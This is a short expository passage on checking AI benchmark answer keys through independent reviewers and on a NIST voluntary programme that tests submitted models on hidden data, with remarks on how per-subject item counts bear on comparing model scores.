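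Outsiders cannot check the answer key or the subject labels from anonymous scores, because they need to see the questions. Evaluators can show the questions to a few independent reviewers who agree not to share them, and publish the error rates those reviewers find in each subject. Other readers would have to trust the reviewers, but they would have an estimate of how many answer key entries and labels are wrong.

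NIST has begun a voluntary programme called AITE, in which developers submit models for testing on hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warned against reading too much into the first results because the programme starts with only a few datasets and tasks. Hidden data protects later tests from leaks, but readers would still need to know the number of items in each subject to judge whether a difference between two models could be chance.
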